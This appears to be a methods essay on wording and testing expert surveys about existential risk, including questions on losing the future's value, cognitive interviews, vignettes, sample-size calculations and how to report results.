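> - **Losing 0%** means getting the best future humanity could realistically achieve. Only about 1 in 10,000 of the ways things could go would be better, and those also count as 0%.
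> - **Losing 100%** means a future no better than if everyone died painlessly today and nothing took our place. Anything worse also counts as 100%.
> - Count losses from any cause, whenever they happen.
>
> Please give probabilities as percentages from 0 to 100. You can use decimals.
>
> 1. Would it be much worse for humanity to die out painlessly today than to get the best future it could realistically achieve? (If not, please go to question 5.)
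> 2. How likely is it that humanity will lose at least 90% of the future's value?
> 3. How likely is it that humanity will lose at least 10% of the future's value?
> 4. (Optional) Imagine 100 equally likely ways the future could go. On average across all 100, including those in which humanity loses nothing, what percentage of the future's value does it lose?
> 5. How likely is it that the future will be worse than if everyone died painlessly today?
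> 6. How likely is it that humanity will die out before 2100?
> 7. Did any question seem to have more than one meaning? If so, which meaning did you choose, and how would your answer change with the other?

A random half of respondents should see question 3 before question 2. The designer can also add a threshold of 50%. People who answer "no" to question 1 skip the questions about percentages of value but can still say whether they expect a future worse than extinction.

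Only question 6 has an end date. If the designer also wants one for questions 2 and 3, the date should apply to the cause rather than to the loss of value. A permanent dictatorship that takes power in 2090 would do nearly all its damage after 2100, so a question about "value lost by 2100" would miss most of it. The wording "because of something that happens before 2100" would include that damage.

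### Ask people to explain their answers

In a cognitive interview, someone answers the draft questions and explains to an interviewer how they understood them. Duke University's *Tipsheet Cognitive Interviews* (2024) suggests prompts such as "How did you decide on your answer?" For this questionnaire, the interviewer should also ask people to restate each question in their own words, describe the future they used for comparison, and name some of the futures they included in their probability estimate.

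Suppose a tester answers 3% to question 2 and explains that she was thinking of a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone. She has probably read "90% of the future's value" as "90% of people". Because 3% looks reasonable, the designer would not have found the mistake from the number alone. The interviewer should let her finish her answer before asking what she took "value" to mean, because asking earlier might make her reconsider.

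Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, recommend at least two rounds of interviews, so that the second can test the corrections made after the first. They report that the usual advice is 5 to 15 interviews per round. That may be too few. In *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) deliberately worded 60 survey questions badly and found 210 different problems with them in 90 interviews. When they drew many smaller samples from these interviews, they found an average of 46 problems in samples of five, 93 in samples of 15 and 169 in samples of 50. Serious problems were more likely than minor ones to show up in small samples, but some were still missed.

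A questionnaire with seven questions has fewer problems to find, but a rare misreading is just as easy to miss. If one person in ten misreads a question, and always reveals it when interviewed, the chance that n interviews will catch it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That gives 41% for five interviews and 79% for 15. It takes 29 interviews to reach 95%.

Bensinger could find only about 117 people to invite, so 29 interviews with experts would use up a quarter of them. Graduate students or researchers in neighbouring fields would be better for the first round, since they can reveal clumsy sentences and misread percentages. A few experts should take part in the second round, because only they will bring the field's own associations to words like "existential". Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that interviewees tend to think harder than ordinary respondents. A question that works in an interview may therefore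 still fail when someone answers it in a hurry.

### Ask people to classify described futures

Interviews depend on what people can say about their own thinking, so it is also useful to describe some futures and ask which ones count. The US Census Bureau did something similar before it redesigned its main employment survey. Campanelli, Rothgeb and Martin, in *The Role of Respondent Comprehension and Interviewer Knowledge*, describe vignettes, short accounts of invented situations, that tested what people understood by "work", "job", "business" and "looking for work". Vignettes can test whether people understand the same words in the same way, which standardised surveys assume, as Martin, Campanelli and Fay (1990) point out in *An Application of Rasch Analysis to Questionnaire Design*.

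For each future in the table, testers say whether humanity has lost at least 10% of the future's value and whether it has lost at least 90%.

| Described future | At least 10%? | At least 90%? | What a split verdict may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A pandemic kills everyone in 2090, and nothing takes humanity's place. | Yes | Yes | Some testers don't use extinction as the 100% point |
| B. A nuclear war kills 90% of people. The survivors' descendants rebuild and achieve the best realistic future. | No | No | Some count deaths instead of the value of the whole future |
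| C. AI systems seize distant galaxies. By your values, humanity achieves 60% of the value it could have had. | Yes | No | Some misread the threshold, or confuse value kept with value lost |
| D. Humanity dies out in 2200. Digital minds it created achieve a future as good, by your values, as humanity's best. | No | No | Some count human extinction as a total loss whatever follows |
| E. A permanent dictatorship keeps people healthy but unfree for a million years. | Depends on values | Depends on values | Different values or different readings |
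| F. Free, happy people live on Earth for a billion years, and nobody settles space. | Depends on values | Depends on values | Different values or different readings |

Suppose 20 testers see future C with the original wording, and all of them know that the loss is 40%. If 11 say C is "drastically worse" than it could have been and nine say it isn't, they must be using different thresholds, and their probabilities would differ for the same reason. With the new wording, all 20 should say that C passes the 10% threshold but not the 90% one. If five still say it passes both, the wording needs more revision.

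Futures E and F need a follow-up question about what share of the value humanity has lost. If two testers both say 60% but only one thinks the loss is at least 90%, they have read the question differently. If one says 5% and the other 99.99%, they disagree about what makes a future good, which the questionnaire allows because it asks people to use their own values.

Testers should give their probabilities before they see these futures, since a list of possible disasters can raise people's estimates. The Census Bureau likewise waited until after the last of four monthly interviews to hold debriefings, in which people explain how they understood a survey. *Vignettes and Respondent Debriefings for Questionnaire Design and Evaluation* (Martin, 2006) discusses such debriefings alongside vignettes. The main survey could end with futures C and F, which would show how real respondents apply the threshold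 and how much their values differ.

### Check that the answers fit together

Comparing a respondent's answers can reveal some mistakes. S(10%) can't be lower than S(90%), and the answer for a 50% threshold must be between them or equal to one of them. The probability of a future worse than extinction can't exceed S(90%), because the questionnaire counts those futures as a loss of 100%.

The average loss in question 4 has to lie within the limits that the threshold answers imply. With thresholds of 10% and 90%, these are

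0.1·S(10%) + 0.8·S(90%) ≤ E[L] ≤ 0.1 + 0.8·S(10%) + 0.1·S(90%)

Suppose a respondent puts the probability of losing at least 10% at 0.30 and of losing at least 90% at 0.10. Her average loss must then be between 11% and 35%. If she gives 5% as her average, she may have reported the loss she thinks most likely instead. The software can show her the range and let her change any of the three numbers. It should also save her original answers, because the number of people who contradict themselves measures how well the questions work.

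Passing the check proves little. Someone who answers 0.90 and 0.05 could give any average between 13% and 82.5% without contradicting herself.

Answers that seem contradictory can reflect a considered view. If a respondent puts extinction before 2100 at 8% and the loss of at least 90% of the future's value at 5%, she may expect humanity to have valuable successors, as in future D. Researchers should ask her about this in the survey before treating it as an error. They should publish results that include people whose answers remain inconsistent, along with a second calculation that excludes them.

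### Compare two wordings

Interviews and vignettes can show that people misread a question, but only a larger experiment can measure how much the wording changes their answers. In a split-ballot experiment, each respondent sees a randomly chosen version of the question, as in AI Impacts' surveys.

The designer needs to calculate the sample size in advance. Suppose 40% of respondents would answer above 10% to one version of a question, and 60% would do so for the other. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed for each version is then

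n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, n is about 97, so the experiment needs 194 people.

A survey with 44 respondents, like Bensinger's, would have only 22 for each version. It would detect this difference about one time in four. The gap would have to be about 41 percentage points, such as 29% against 70%, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Distinguishing 45% from 55% with the same chance takes about 392 respondents for each version. Tests that use the exact answers, not just whether they are above or below 10%, can often work with somewhat fewer respondents, but 44 would still be too few.

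If the field has fewer than 194 willing experts, a designer can show everyone both versions in random order and compare each person's two answers. This removes most of the variation that comes from people's different beliefs. Suppose answers to each version have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the correlation between people's two answers is 0.8. With 44 people, the designer could reliably detect a difference in means of about 25 points by splitting them into two groups, or about 8 points by having everyone answer both versions.

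The drawback of asking each person both versions is that people remember their first answer. Someone who notices that the questions are meant to be equivalent may repeat her number, which hides the effect of the wording, and someone who assumes that the designer expects a difference may invent one. Leaving a week or two between the versions helps. Randomizing the order also lets the designer compare just people's first answers, although with 22 people in each group that comparison is weak.

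The designer should ask respondents who change their answer to explain why. If several say that "drastically" had made them think only of extinction, the designer learns more about the cause from their explanations than from the size of the average change.

### If experts have no settled answer

Experts may have no definite probability in mind, which can make careful wording seem pointless. Many of Bensinger's respondents wrote that their numbers were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently after more thought. One gave ranges instead, from 0.1 to 0.5 for the safety-research question and from 0.1 to 0.9 for the intentions question. In a survey by Clarke and colleagues, respondents' median confidence in their estimates of different AI scenarios was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

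Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents to such surveys were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in AI Impacts' survey and complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. (This doesn't show that learning about the subject makes people worry, since people who aren't worried have less reason to study it.) Some experts may therefore be thinking about the question for the first time when they answer it.

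Asking the same question again after a few weeks shows how stable people's answers are. Suppose people's underlying views have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each answer also varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between the two rounds would be 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8. Random variation of this size matters a lot for one person's answer, but it would add an error of only about 1.5 points to the average of 44 people. If the correlation were close to zero, the survey would have found almost no lasting differences of opinion and would be unsuitable for comparing individuals.

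A survey can also ask for a range. "How low and how high might your answer go if you spent a week on this question?" is easier to interpret than an unexplained request for a range of probabilities. A reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking people both for their own view and for the view they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. He expected respondents to differ less on the second. Someone whose number changes from day to day may be switching between the two views.

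A comment box lets respondents explain their reasoning. This partly meets Dietterich's and van Erven's objections, because people can name the mechanism they have in mind. But some may think of reasons only after choosing a number.

None of this can correct an error that all the respondents share. If they have all read the same high estimate, their answers may be stable, confident and too high. Their ranges may also be too narrow, since people are often overconfident, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty better, but few people who publish estimates of existential risk report having had any.

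Dietterich would prefer to fund research that examines each risk and benefit in detail, which would give policymakers something better than a quick guess. A survey can't replace that research, but the research can't avoid judgement either. In Beard and colleagues' review of published estimates, every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Katja Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this. A survey can do that even if many answers are rough.

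### Report the results

Survey organisers should report every question exactly as respondents saw it, including the definitions, the order and the answer format. They should also report how many people they invited, how they chose them and how many replied. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to AI Impacts' survey, suspected that junior people were more likely to answer because they receive less email. Readers can assess suspicions like hers only if they know who was invited and who took part.

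Reports should give the distribution of answers as well as the median. If half of the respondents answer 2% and half answer 80%, the median is 41%, which no respondent gave. The mean can also mislead when a few answers are extreme. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives the mean, median, quartiles and number of answers for each group and each version of its forecasting questions. For one forecast, the median year given by members of the public was 2050, but the mean was 2118. Three-quarters of them named 2070 or earlier, so a few very late dates must have raised the mean.

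Bensinger plotted each respondent's two answers as a point and published the individual answers without names. The same kind of graph would suit the model questionnaire, with S(90%) on the horizontal axis and S(10%) on the vertical axis. Points for people who expect either almost no loss or almost total loss would be close to the diagonal, and points for those who expect middling losses would be well above it. A point below the diagonal would mean that the respondent's two answers contradict each other.

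Publishing individual answers also lets other researchers combine them correctly. Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying one group median by another. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that someone will build superintelligent AI, and put the risk of extinction if that happens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. Both medians are 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives overall risks of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09.

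Answers for different thresholds should be reported separately. If one group gives a mean probability of 0.4 for losing at least 10% of the future's value, and another gives 0.1 for losing at least 90%, the combined mean is 0.25 if the groups are equally large. It falls to 0.16 if four-fifths of the respondents are in the second group, although nobody's opinion has changed. Combining estimates from different studies causes the same problem. The estimates that Beard and colleagues reviewed concerned outcomes ranging from a global catastrophe to human extinction, and some didn't specify the severity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the earlier survey's question and lists the differences beside the comparison, and anyone who compares such results should do the same.

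A short summary can still include what readers need, as in this example with invented numbers: "We invited 120 AI safety researchers, and 60 replied. Their median probability that humanity will lose at least 90% of the value of the best future it could realistically achieve was 12%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 3% to 40%, and five people answered above 80%."
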